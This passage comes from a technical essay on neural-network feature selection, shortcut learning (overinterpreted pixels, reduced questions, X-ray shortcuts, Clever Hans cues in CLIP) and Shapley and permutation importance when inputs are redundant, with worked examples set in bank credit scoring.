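where g is an ordinary network and θ_j is the direct weight of input j. Training minimizes the prediction error plus λ·Σ|θ_j|, under the condition that every first-layer weight W_jk attached to input j satisfies

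|W_jk| ≤ M·|θ_j|.

The direct weight caps the input's weights in the first hidden layer. With M = 10 and θ_j = 0.02, none can exceed 0.2. If θ_j = 0, those weights are all zero and the input can't affect the output. Setting M = 0 leaves only the linear part, and as M grows without limit, the cap disappears.

Training then proceeds as follows.

1. Train the network on all inputs without a penalty.
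2. Increase λ slightly and take ordinary gradient steps, following each with a correction that shrinks the direct weights and enforces the caps.
3. Record which inputs still have a nonzero θ_j.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until no inputs remain.

The method produces a series of networks that use fewer and fewer inputs, with about as much computation as a single model requires. Lemhadri and colleagues tested it on housing data with 13 real columns and 13 columns of random noise. The network with the lowest test error used 13 inputs, 12 of them real.

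Stochastic gates control the inputs differently. *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) multiplies each input by a gate

z_j = max(0, min(1, μ_j + ε_j)),

where training adjusts μ_j, and ε_j is fresh random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The noise makes it possible to adjust an on-off choice gradually. The penalty is proportional to the expected number of open gates,

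λ·Σ P(z_j > 0) = λ·Σ Φ(μ_j/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, a gate with μ_j = 0.5 is open 84% of the time, and one with μ_j = −1 only 2% of the time. After training, the noise is switched off, and every input with μ_j ≤ 0 is excluded. *GRAFT* (2026) builds the same gates into a model that predicts how long patients survive.

Exact copies affect the two methods differently. Take a LassoNet that uses x₁ but not its copy x₂. Multiply all of x₁'s weights by a fraction t, and give x₂ the same weights multiplied by 1 − t. The predictions don't change, the caps still hold, and

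|tθ| + |(1 − t)θ| = |θ|.

So the penalty, like the L1 penalty in the two-weight model, doesn't favor any split. Stochastic gates do favor dropping a copy, because the penalty is λ for one fully open gate and 2λ for two. They also don't depend on the columns' units the way the L1 penalty does. But the penalty is the same whichever copy stays, so starting values and noise determine which one that is.

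*Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks* (Dinh and Ho, 2020) proves that a related method with two rounds selects exactly the right inputs with probability approaching 1 as the data grow. The first round penalizes the size of each input's first-layer weights. The second does so again but divides each input's penalty by a power of its size in the first round, which penalizes weak inputs much more heavily. The proof covers deep networks with smooth activation functions and assumes that the outcome comes from a network of the given form, plus noise. It doesn't resolve the problem of redundant inputs, because it also assumes that no inputs are perfectly correlated. With exact copies, the second round would amplify an arbitrary difference left by the first. If the first round left the copies with sizes of 0.9 and 0.1, the second could penalize the smaller one nine times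 as heavily.

An arbitrary choice does less harm when people can see it. If the bank's developers notice that the model kept the annual salary and dropped the monthly one, they can ask which supplier is more reliable and reverse the choice if necessary. Rudin makes a similar point about the Rashomon set. When many models are good, an algorithm's choice among them is unstable, but experts can also pick one that makes sense to them.

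### Selectors that choose for each case

Some models choose different inputs for different cases. *Contextual Feature Selection with Conditional Stochastic Gates* (2023) lets the probability that a gate is open depend on context variables. A bank could use this to select different columns for younger and older borrowers, and each prediction would then come with its own short list of inputs.

Jethani and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that such a list can be badly misleading. Suppose one network, the selector, receives all four columns of the table and passes a single one to a second network, the predictor. If training adjusts both together, the selector could learn to pass on the coin toss N for every borrower who will default and column B for everyone else. The predictor could then be right every time just by using which column it received. In the bank's records, the reason for every rejection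 would be a coin toss.

One remedy is to train the predictor first, on columns picked at random, and then keep it fixed. A random pick is unrelated to the outcome, so the predictor can learn only from the values it receives. When it receives N, its best estimate is the overall default rate of 25%, and the selector gains nothing by passing N on. The predictor must work well with any selection of columns, which makes it harder to train than one that always receives the same inputs.

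### How well the selectors work

A visible selection helps only if it contains the right inputs. *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods* (Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such methods find the relevant columns in artificial tables with 1,000 rows and up to 2,048 columns. In the ring task, a row was positive if the point defined by two columns lay on a ring. In the XOR task, it was positive if exactly one of two columns was above 0.5. Other tables combined these tasks. The score was the share of relevant columns among the top-ranked ones, averaged over tables of different widths.

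| Method | Ring | XOR | Ring and XOR | Ring, XOR and a sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100% | 54.5% | 88.8% | 85.3% |
| mRMR, a filter that avoids overlapping columns | 100% | 11.4% | 81.7% | 74.7% |
| LassoNet | 34.8% | 81.8% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| DeepPINK | 21.2% | 34.1% | 21.2% | 48.3% |

LassoNet did best on XOR, where it found both columns every time in tables of up to 512 columns. Decision trees struggle with XOR because splitting on either column alone doesn't separate the classes at all. On the other tasks, the forests were far ahead. Passemiers and colleagues attribute the networks' poor results largely to overfitting, since a plain network needed only 64 useless columns to memorize 1,000 labels unrelated to them. LassoNet did not memorize the labels even with 2,048 columns.

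On 11 real datasets, random forests ranked best on average and LassoNet second, although many of the differences were small. The forests took 11 seconds on average and LassoNet nearly two hours. The neural methods used small networks with mostly standard settings. Better tuning might have helped them somewhat, but a plain network still predicted poorly on the wide tables after the researchers tuned it separately for them.

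Another benchmark, by Cherepanova and colleagues (2023), introduced a neural method called Deep Lasso and reported that networks did better with the columns it selected than with those chosen by tree-based methods. In *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026) criticize the benchmark for using only 12 datasets and for tuning the tree-based methods over a narrower range than earlier work had. They also object that it used tree models only to choose columns for networks, not as predictors. That objection is weaker, because a comparison of selectors needs to keep the predictor the same.

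Ebiele and colleagues also give a more general reason for caution. In the 28 filter studies they reviewed, the new methods beat every competitor on an average of 78% of datasets. That figure fell from 100% in studies before 2010 to 68.5% in the 2020s, while the average number of competitors rose from 2.6 to 7.7. The review counted only each study's most favorable setup, which raises all of these percentages.

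*SelectArena*, by Schäfer, Matus and colleagues (2026), is the largest general comparison so far. It covers 15 methods, including random selection as a baseline, on 71 real datasets. All 15 methods select columns before the final model is trained, so the results don't directly measure selection inside a network, such as LassoNet or gates. The researchers trained five kinds of model on the selected columns. They also measured stability, which is how similar the selections remain when the rows are resampled, and validity, which is the share of selected columns that come from the original table after columns of random noise are added.

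Accurate selectors were often weak on stability and validity. Random forests and single decision trees gave some of the best predictions, but their selections were less stable. Of the high-performing methods, only the F-test and mutual information also ranked high on stability and validity. Both score each column separately. The F-test is based on correlation, while mutual information also detects nonlinear relationships. Even for TabICLv2, a pretrained model for tables, the improvement over random selection varied by 15.8 percentage points between methods.

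The F-test may be stable partly because it ignores redundancy. If two salary columns both predict default, it gives both a high score in every sample. A method that keeps only one may pick the monthly salary in one sample and the annual salary in the next. This counts as instability even though the predictions are equally good. The F-test would also miss both columns of an XOR task, since neither is associated with the outcome on its own.

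Koller and Sahami's Markov blanket method is designed to remove redundant columns, but it rejected noise less well than random selection did. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that it may discard redundant columns, which are common in real data, before it discards noise. Every method in the benchmark had to return a fixed number of columns, so one that removed useful duplicates first would have had to keep noise to reach that number. They acknowledge that this rule may understate the performance of methods that normally determine how many columns to keep. They also stopped each selection after an hour and filled any remaining places at random, which affected up to 47% of runs for the slowest method.

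### What the constraints cost in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, at least for tables whose columns already have clear meanings. The most relevant example for a bank is a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. Entrants had to predict credit default with an opaque model and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed just as well on the data, and an additive model that Rudin had helped develop won one prize.

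Caruana and colleagues compared the AUC of several models on their two medical tasks.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

Adding pairs of inputs made the additive model the most accurate on the first task and practically equal to boosted trees on the second. The pneumonia test set contained only about 470 deaths, so the small differences there may be due to chance. Simpler constraints can reduce performance substantially. In the older study, the researchers chose logistic regression over the networks and gave up 0.09 of AUC on one dataset.

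A readable model can also be easier to improve. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the accuracy of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came from studying readable models to find and correct errors in the data. A comparison on a fixed dataset leaves out both this benefit and the hours spent on corrections. Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models can require considerable expertise and computation.

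None of these comparisons included pretrained models such as TabPFN, which did not yet exist. To find out how much accuracy it would lose under a constraint today, a bank would have to train an additive model and the best available network on its own loans and compare their errors, as Rudin's weaker proposal would require.

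## Do trained networks depend on inputs the task does not need?

Whether hidden selection matters depends partly on what networks do with unnecessary inputs. If training left those inputs unused, the bank's missing list of columns would be a minor inconvenience. Shah and colleagues' networks did depend on one coordinate out of fifty interchangeable ones, but the researchers had built the data that way. Such dependence is harder to judge in photographs, text and medical scans because nobody knows in advance which inputs the task needs.

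### Confident predictions from a few pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, measured how much of a photograph a trained network could lose and still classify it with confidence. They began with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A sufficient input subset is a small set S of pixels for which

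f_c(x_S) ≥ τ,

where c is the class the network predicts, f_c is its confidence in that class, x_S is the picture with every pixel outside S masked, and τ is a chosen threshold. The search starts from the whole picture.

1. Mask each remaining pixel in turn, by replacing it with the average value over all pictures, and record the network's confidence.
2. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss lowers the confidence least.
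3. Repeat until no pixels remain.
4. Restore pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the confidence reaches τ.

With the confidence threshold τ at 99%, the subsets for three kinds of network averaged between 22 and 26 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture. Carter and colleagues also kept only 5% of the pixels in each test picture, about 51, and masked the rest. One network classified these masked pictures with 92.5% accuracy, the same as for whole pictures, and was slightly more confident about them.

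People did much worse than the networks. Four volunteers looked at 100 pictures that the networks had classified correctly and confidently. They named the right class for 19.2% of the pictures when shown 5% of the pixels, 40.0% when shown 30%, and 68.2% when shown half. Guessing would give 10%. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network is highly confident about pixels in which a person can find nothing meaningful.

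The same search is impractical on ImageNet, where each picture has 89,401 pixels and would take about four billion runs of the network. The researchers instead used gradients to rank the pixels and masked 100 at a time. Inception v3, a widely used classifier, needed on average 9.1% of a picture to stay 90% confident. The unmasked pixels were concentrated near the borders, although the object is usually near the center. In a picture of a pizza they outlined the plate and the table, and in a picture of a traffic light they showed sky.

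### What a sufficient subset proves

The search can't establish that Inception recognizes pizzas by their tables. Suppose a network has to choose between two classes, and a picture contains ten patches that each add 5 to the log-odds of the correct one. Log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the network's confidence, so 99% corresponds to 4.6. A single patch gives 5, or 99.3%, so the search will end with one patch. On the whole picture, the log-odds are 50, and masking the patch that the search kept would lower them only to 45. The other nine patches are redundant for this network, even though it uses them when it sees the whole picture.

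Which pixels are kept also depends on the search method. The way the program broke ties made one CIFAR-10 network seem to favor the bottom border. When Carter and colleagues tried the faster search on CIFAR-10, it found more pixels near the edges than the slower one had. As they point out, every subset is sufficient whichever method finds it. But the border pattern on ImageNet came only from the faster search, so it is weak evidence that the network normally relies on borders.

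The surviving pixels may also have no real connection to the class. Networks are often overconfident about strange inputs, and a search for high confidence tends to find such cases. In one test, a network had 94.8% accuracy on images reduced to the 5% of pixels selected using that same network. A second network of the same design, trained from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on those images.

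Carter and colleagues answered this doubt by training new networks on only the pixels the search had kept. On CIFAR-10, these networks were about as accurate as networks trained on whole pictures. On ImageNet, with 10% of the pixels, accuracy was 71.4%, compared with 77.2% for whole pictures. In their summary, they describe border pixels as sufficient for training, but the training pictures were not limited to border pixels. They conclude that the kept pixels contain real statistical patterns that a network can learn and apply to new pictures.

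Their own results suggest another explanation for much of the CIFAR-10 accuracy. ResNet20 scored 92.5% when trained on whole pictures and 94.9% when trained on only the 5% of pixels that ResNet18, a larger network, had selected. Deleting 95% of a picture can't add information about what it shows, so the extra accuracy probably came from the selection. In both the training and test pictures, ResNet18 had kept the pixels that best supported its own prediction, and a new network could learn to read that prediction from them. Conversely, ResNet18's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 92.5% when it trained on pixels that ResNet20 had selected. Jethani and colleagues warned in 2021 about the same problem, in which selectors reveal the answer through their choice of column.

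Randomly chosen pixels can't reveal a prediction through the choice itself, so they give better evidence than selected pixels that photographs contain a great deal of redundancy. Networks trained on a random 5% of each CIFAR-10 picture reached 50% to 54% accuracy. On ImageNet, Inception trained on a random 10% reached 64.5%, not far below the 71.4% for selected pixels. The standard Inception network, trained on whole pictures, classified only 0.75% of the randomly reduced pictures correctly. It couldn't use the remaining information in that form, which shows that what a network uses can differ from what the task needs.

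The first of two remedies Carter and colleagues tried was to average the outputs of several networks, which raised accuracy and enlarged the sufficient subsets. They regard larger subsets as a sign of less overinterpretation, because people recognize more when they see more pixels. But averaging would enlarge the subsets even if every network still responded to a meaningless patch. If a patch adds 5 to the log-odds of only one network out of five, it adds 1 to the average, and it takes five such patches to pass 99% confidence.

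The second remedy, input dropout, deletes a random fifth of the pixels from every picture in training and testing. It lowered the three networks' accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points on ordinary test pictures but raised it by 5.3 to 6.3 points on pictures with added blur, noise and other damage. This result is more useful than subset size because it measures accuracy under changed conditions. However, some of the damage was random noise, which resembles the missing pixels these networks were trained with.

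### Questions cut to one word

Two years earlier, a similar experiment on text had led to a different diagnosis. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, used input reduction, which deletes the least important word of a sentence again and again for as long as the network's prediction stays the same. The importance of word x_i in a sentence x is

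g(x_i | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without x_i),

where f(y | x) is the network's confidence in its original prediction y. In practice, they estimated this from gradients and tried several deletion orders to find the shortest result.

Feng and colleagues removed words from the inputs of networks trained on three tasks, and found that they could cut sentences to about two words without changing the prediction. One network answered questions about a paragraph. It answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" correctly with a confidence of 0.78, and gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91 when only the word "did" was left. Another network judged whether one sentence contradicted another. When "Two man is dancing on the street" was cut to "dancing", it still predicted a contradiction, though its confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.71. Overall, confidence fell slightly on two tasks and rose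 on the third, answering questions about pictures.

Only the question or the second sentence was shortened. The paragraph, picture or first sentence stayed complete, so the network given only "did" as its question still had the whole passage about Tesla. People given the same material mostly couldn't answer, which shows that they needed the missing words.

Feng and colleagues blame the networks' overconfidence more than patterns in the data. Ordinary training raises a network's confidence in correct answers but does not train it to be uncertain about meaningless inputs. To test this explanation, they trained the networks further to give uncertain outputs on the reduced sentences. Accuracy on complete sentences hardly changed, but reduction stopped earlier and the remaining text made more sense.

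| Task | Words left | Words left after further training | People's accuracy, complete text | People's accuracy, reduced text | People's accuracy, reduced text after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 2.27 | 4.97 | 80.6% | 31.7% | 51.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 1.50 | 2.20 | 76.4% | 27.7% | 32.4% |
| Questions about a picture | 2.30 | 2.87 | 76.1% | 40.6% | 51.9% |

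(The accuracies in the second row are for sentences that do follow, and those in the first row measure overlap with the correct answer.)

The change supports their diagnosis, since a network that depended on "did" would have lost accuracy when the extra training made that word uninformative. But overconfidence may not be the whole explanation. When they gave 150 reduced sentences from the contradiction task to a network of a different design, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. Overconfidence peculiar to one network would not produce this much agreement. A likely reason is that some words in the second sentence predict the answer in that dataset. Feng and colleagues mention that other researchers had trained networks to do this task from the second sentence alone.

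The first word deleted can be more informative than the words left at the end. One passage described where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, had practiced, and the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" "Broncos" had the lowest importance score, so it was deleted first. Without it, a reader can't tell which team the question means, yet the network gave the same answer with about the same confidence. The network made little use of a word the task needs, which is the opposite of depending on inputs the task does not need. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would be a stronger test, because the correct answer would then change.

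With photographs too, training a network on only some of the inputs tests the data. It can show that those inputs are enough for the task, as long as the way they were selected doesn't reveal the label. To find out whether an existing network relies on a cue, researchers have to test it on images where the cue no longer predicts the outcome. The most thorough example comes from medical imaging.

### Diagnosing COVID-19 from the wrong part of the X-ray

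Early in the pandemic, many teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that the positive and negative X-rays usually came from different places. They built a similar collection from 112,120 negative X-rays taken at one American hospital and 408 positive ones that other researchers had gathered from scientific publications and websites. In such a collection, a network could use any consistent difference between the sources to predict which X-rays were labelled positive.

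DeGrave and colleagues also assembled a second collection that seemed safer. Its 96,270 negative X-rays came from one hospital in Valencia, and its 1,596 positive ones came from hospitals in the same region. They trained networks on each collection and tested them on both. They report an AUC above 0.99 on new X-rays from the collection used for training, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on the other. Guessing scores 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over chance, even when they were trained on the collection from a single region.

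DeGrave and colleagues tested several possible causes of this drop other than reliance on inputs the task does not need. Simpler models showed the same drop, so excess complexity did not explain it. The collections also defined positive cases differently. X-rays chosen for publication tend to show visible disease, while some Spanish patients had only a positive laboratory test. Counting only patients whose X-rays showed signs of COVID-19 according to a radiologist did not eliminate the drop either.

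The researchers next mapped the pixels that most influenced the classifiers. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, arrows added for publication, and the edges of the image. The researchers then trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease, but they also added or removed the letters and altered the borders. The classifiers usually assigned the altered X-rays to the opposite class.

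To confirm that the letters mattered, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray rose from about one in a million to almost 50% (log-odds of −13.86 to −0.01). Swapping random patches of the same size had a larger effect in only four of 1,000 trials. The probability for the positive X-ray fell only to 98.8% (log-odds of 10.00 to 4.37), so the network must also have used something else. In another negative X-ray, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appear in the positive collection, multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by more than 600.

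The exchange shows that the network used the letters, at least in this pair, and the results on the other collection show that relying on source-specific cues hurt performance. DeGrave and colleagues go further and conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of disease. They argue that some misleading cues work in both collections. For example, a network can tell a patient's sex from an X-ray in either collection, which would help it if men and women had different infection rates. This makes their conclusion plausible, but they didn't measure how much such cues contributed to the remaining performance. Their argument also means that a good score at a second hospital doesn't prove that a network relies on the lungs.

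*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) had already found that knowing a patient's hospital could help predict pneumonia more than it should. A network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems reached an AUC of 0.931 on their patients and 0.815 at a third. Ranking patients from the first two systems only by how common pneumonia was at their hospital gave an AUC of 0.861. Networks did significantly worse at outside hospitals in only three of five comparisons.

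*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) looked for specific cues in X-ray collections before any diagnostic network was trained. It used networks built to detect a single property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network could separate positive from negative X-rays, that property was a possible shortcut. Sharpness and contrast each separated the two classes in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This method can rule out only the cues that researchers think to test.

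Changing the data seems to help more than changing the network. DeGrave and Janizek recommend in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that every hospital in a study supply both COVID-positive and COVID-negative X-rays. Haynes found that networks first trained on other chest X-rays, instead of everyday photographs, lost less accuracy on new collections and depended less on regions outside the lungs.

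The Valencia result is the most worrying part of the study for a developer who lets the network choose its inputs. The data came from a reasonable source, and the AUC on new patients, which was above 0.99, gave no sign of a problem.

### Cues inherited from pretrained models

Many developers now fit a small classifier to the learned features of a large pretrained network instead of training a network from scratch, so a cue favored in the original training can affect many later tasks. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied this problem in models trained without class labels. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

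One of the models was CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures from the internet with their captions. Kauffmann and colleagues fitted a classifier to its features to distinguish eight kinds of truck. To explain why CLIP treats two pictures as similar, they used an attribution method, which highlighted a written logo in the corner of photographs of garbage trucks. They then inserted the logo into every test picture, so it no longer indicated any particular class. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Three other networks lost at most 0.6 percentage points on the same pictures, so CLIP's drop was not just due to the logo covering part of the truck.

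To repair CLIP, the researchers removed from an early layer the learned features that responded most to text. Accuracy was then 85.2% on the original pictures and 85.0% on those with the logo. CLIP had been using text that this task didn't need.

Text was useful in CLIP's original training, however, because words in a picture often help to identify its caption, so Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the effect more to the training objective than to flaws in the data. Two models trained to match different crops of the same photograph responded mainly to the people holding the fish when the task was to identify fish. On a balanced set of fish pictures that all contained people, their accuracy fell by 3.6 and 7.5 points. An ordinary supervised network lost 2.0 points on the same set, so part of the drop may be because these pictures were harder.

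They also examined PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images, using X-rays from the same sources as DeGrave and colleagues' first collection. A classifier built on it was 88.6% accurate with both classes weighted equally. But it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the COVID-negative X-rays that came from the same source as the positive ones. That was ten of only 25 X-rays, and because the two studies share sources, the result does not independently confirm the earlier one. The similarity maps again highlighted text on the images.

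A harmless improvement in the data can also expose such a cue. In factory inspection, a simple detector flagged products whose pictures differed, pixel by pixel, from those of flawless ones. It missed 4% of defects at first, but 26% after the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures. The new method smoothed out fine pixel noise that had been raising the detector's scores. Blurring every picture before analysis solved most of the problem. This detector has no learned features, but PatchCore, which uses a pretrained network, also lost accuracy. Kauffmann and colleagues present their work as the first to show such effects in unsupervised learning, although *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had reported them in every detector it tested. In that study, combining several detectors reduced the effect.

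More training data will not necessarily remove these cues. In the compression theory of Marty and colleagues, a network adopts a more complex feature only if it saves more bits on the data than its longer description adds. Suppose that reading the lungs takes 900 more bits to describe than reading the letters on an X-ray, and that the lungs predict the diagnosis perfectly. If each class comes from its own hospital, the letters also predict it perfectly, and the network never switches to the lungs. If the hospitals contribute a few mixed cases, so that using the letters takes 0.01 extra bits per X-ray, the network switches at 900/0.01 = 90,000 X-rays. With a better mixture and 0.3 extra bits per X-ray, it switches at 3,000. According to the theory, then, more varied sources should help more than additional X-rays from the same ones.

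There is much less evidence on recent large models. Feng and colleagues used language networks from 2017, CLIP dates from 2021, and Marty and colleagues' networks were small. Kauffmann and colleagues expect their attribution methods to work on large language models too, but they tested them only on images. The logo experiment would be a good template for a study of recent large models, because it changes one suspected cue, compares several networks on the same altered inputs, and tests whether removing the learned feature restores the lost accuracy.

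## Can importance be divided among inputs that carry the same information?

Swapping the letters on an X-ray tests one suspected cue. The bank's auditor usually wants something broader, such as a score for how much each column mattered. If two columns carry the same information, the scores depend on the procedure used to calculate them.

Let x1 and x2 be identical inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the outcome equal their shared value. The models x1, x2 and (x1 + x2)/2 all predict the outcome perfectly on every row that can occur. Training can produce any of them, depending on units and random starting weights. The table gives the score for x1 first, then the score for x2. The Shapley values are for a row in which both inputs equal 1.

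| Procedure | Model x1 | Model x2 | Model (x1 + x2)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley values | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Squared error added by permuting each input | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Squared error added by removing each input and retraining | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

As in the audit section, interventional Shapley values fill in missing inputs from randomly chosen rows, while conditional ones use only rows that match the known inputs. For a linear model with weights β, the interventional value of input i is β_i(x_i − μ_i), where μ_i is the input's mean, so an input with zero weight gets a value of 0. For the conditional values, either input alone determines the prediction, so v is 0 for the empty set and 1 for every other set. Each input therefore gets ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5, whichever model the bank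 uses.

Permuting x1 replaces it with an unrelated draw x1′. The first model's error is then x1 − x1′, which has an average square of 1 + 1 = 2. The third model's error is half as large, so its average square is 0.5. Removing either input and retraining does not increase the error, because the model can use the other copy.

The model 3x1 − 2x2 also predicts perfectly. Its interventional values are 3 and −2, and permuting its inputs adds 18 and 8 to the squared error. Such scores can be arbitrarily large in models that fit the data equally well. Only the sum of the two interventional values is the same for all four models.

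### Conditional and interventional values

Researchers disagree about whether an input the model ignores should get credit. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that it should not. Their example is the model f = x1 with two binary inputs, x1 and x2, that are always equal. When both equal 1, conditional values give each input 1/4, even though changing x2 does not change the output.

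They distinguish a borrower's real characteristics from the numbers typed into the program. Real income and real savings are linked, but someone can change one number in the program without changing the other. To explain the program, an analyst has to ask how such a change would affect the output. The other inputs keep their ordinary distribution, as they do when interventional values are calculated.

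The dispute matters in practice because the creators of SHAP, the most widely used software for Shapley values, defined the values with conditional expectations but computed them with interventional expectations as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the values should have been defined with interventional expectations, and that attempts to approximate the conditional ones more closely were therefore misguided.

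Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) made such an attempt in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. If an analyst knows only some of a borrower's inputs, the conditional expectation of the model's prediction given those inputs is the guess with the lowest expected squared error. Aas and colleagues warn that ignoring the dependence between inputs can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model. But they judge accuracy by closeness to conditional values, so their experiments show how well a method computes those values and can't show that they are the right target. Computing conditional values also requires the distribution of the missing inputs given the known ones, which analysts seldom have.

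Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value. They then set the top-ranked inputs to their averages one by one, and the predicted odds of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking.

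That result was nearly guaranteed, because in this kind of model, setting input i to its average changes the log-odds by exactly β_i(x_i − μ_i), which is its interventional value. The experiment confirms that these values describe the model's formula, but a real applicant who raised their income would probably change several other inputs too.

For the opposite case, Chen and colleagues used gene activity in leukemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a linear model with an L1 penalty, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values identified more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values. A biologist choosing genes for laboratory tests has no reason to care which of several interchangeable genes one model happened to keep.

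A different penalty, the elastic net, spreads weight over correlated inputs during training. Interventional values for a model trained with it recovered about as many true genes as the conditional calculation did. Fitting this model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

Conditional values can also be nonzero for columns the model never received. Chen and colleagues used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict deaths within five years, then calculated values for body mass index too. Its interventional value was zero, but its conditional value was not, and including it reduced the credit given to the other inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that Adler and colleagues, whose audit looks for proxies, would count this as an advantage. If the law barred the bank from using a column, a conditional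 value could show that the remaining columns stand in for it.

The same property makes conditional scores easy to dilute. If the analyst lists a third copy of x1, each copy gets 1/3 instead of 1/2, even though the model and its predictions stay the same. With nine copies, each would get 1/9 and could rank below a minor input, even if x1 determines every prediction.

Another option is to use knowledge of which inputs cause which. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) defines an input's contribution by setting its value and letting the effects spread to other inputs. In the earlier example, the model is x2 and both inputs equal 1. If x1 causes x2, setting x1 also sets x2, and each input gets 0.5. If x2 causes x1, setting x1 does not change x2, so x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 1. The method gives a principled way to divide the credit, but it requires causal knowledge that the table does not contain. *Rational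 Shapley Values* (2021) recommends the method for explaining the process that generated the data, at least where analysts can put the inputs in a partial causal order.

### Scores from impossible inputs

Permuting one of two identical inputs creates rows that never occur, such as x1 = 2 and x2 = −1. Interventional Shapley values have the same problem because they combine one borrower's values with another's. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model whose inputs include gender and pregnancy. Permuting pregnancy tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

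This does little harm for a linear model. Hooker and Mentch prove that permuting input j increases the squared error by an average of 2β_j² times the input's variance, regardless of its correlation with other inputs. This formula gives the 2 and 0.5 in the table. A flexible model is harder to interpret because the training data did not determine its output on impossible rows.

In one simulation, an outcome depended on ten inputs with known weights. The first five had equal weights, and the first two had a correlation of 0.9. With 2,000 rows, random forests and neural networks both ranked the correlated pair above the other three inputs with the same weight, and often above an input whose true weight was 20% larger. When all inputs were independent, the rankings were correct.

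The forest and the neural networks went wrong in different ways. In a smaller test, the outcome depended only on x1, and x2 was strongly correlated with x1. Away from the data, the forest's predictions began to depend on x2, because each tree averaged outcomes from whichever part of the data its splits reached. The networks' predictions varied widely from one training run to the next, which also raised x2's score.

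To measure an input's importance, Hooker and Mentch recommend either removing it and retraining the model, or conditional permutation, which draws new values for the input from its distribution given the other inputs. In a linear model where the input has coefficient β = 1 and the two inputs have variance 1 and correlation ρ, ordinary permutation adds 2 to the squared error, conditional permutation adds 2(1 − ρ²), and removal with retraining adds 1 − ρ². At ρ = 0.9, the increases are 2, 0.38 and 0.19. On real bicycle-rental data, temperature ranked high by ordinary permutation but quite low when they retrained the model on the permuted column.

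*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes three ways to keep the altered rows realistic without retraining. One restricts the permutation as follows.

1. Replace every value with a normal score, the value that has the same rank in a standard normal distribution.
2. Predict the scores in column j from those in the other columns, and record the errors of that prediction.
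3. Shuffle these errors among the rows and add them back to the predicted scores.
4. Convert the results to the column's original units and run the unchanged model on them.

They prove that the new rows follow the original distribution if a Gaussian copula describes the inputs, that is, if the inputs' normal scores are jointly normal. Real tables may not meet this condition. Another method applies the same conversion and then generates knockoffs, the synthetic twins described in the audit section. The remaining method changes each input only slightly, between neighboring points on a grid.

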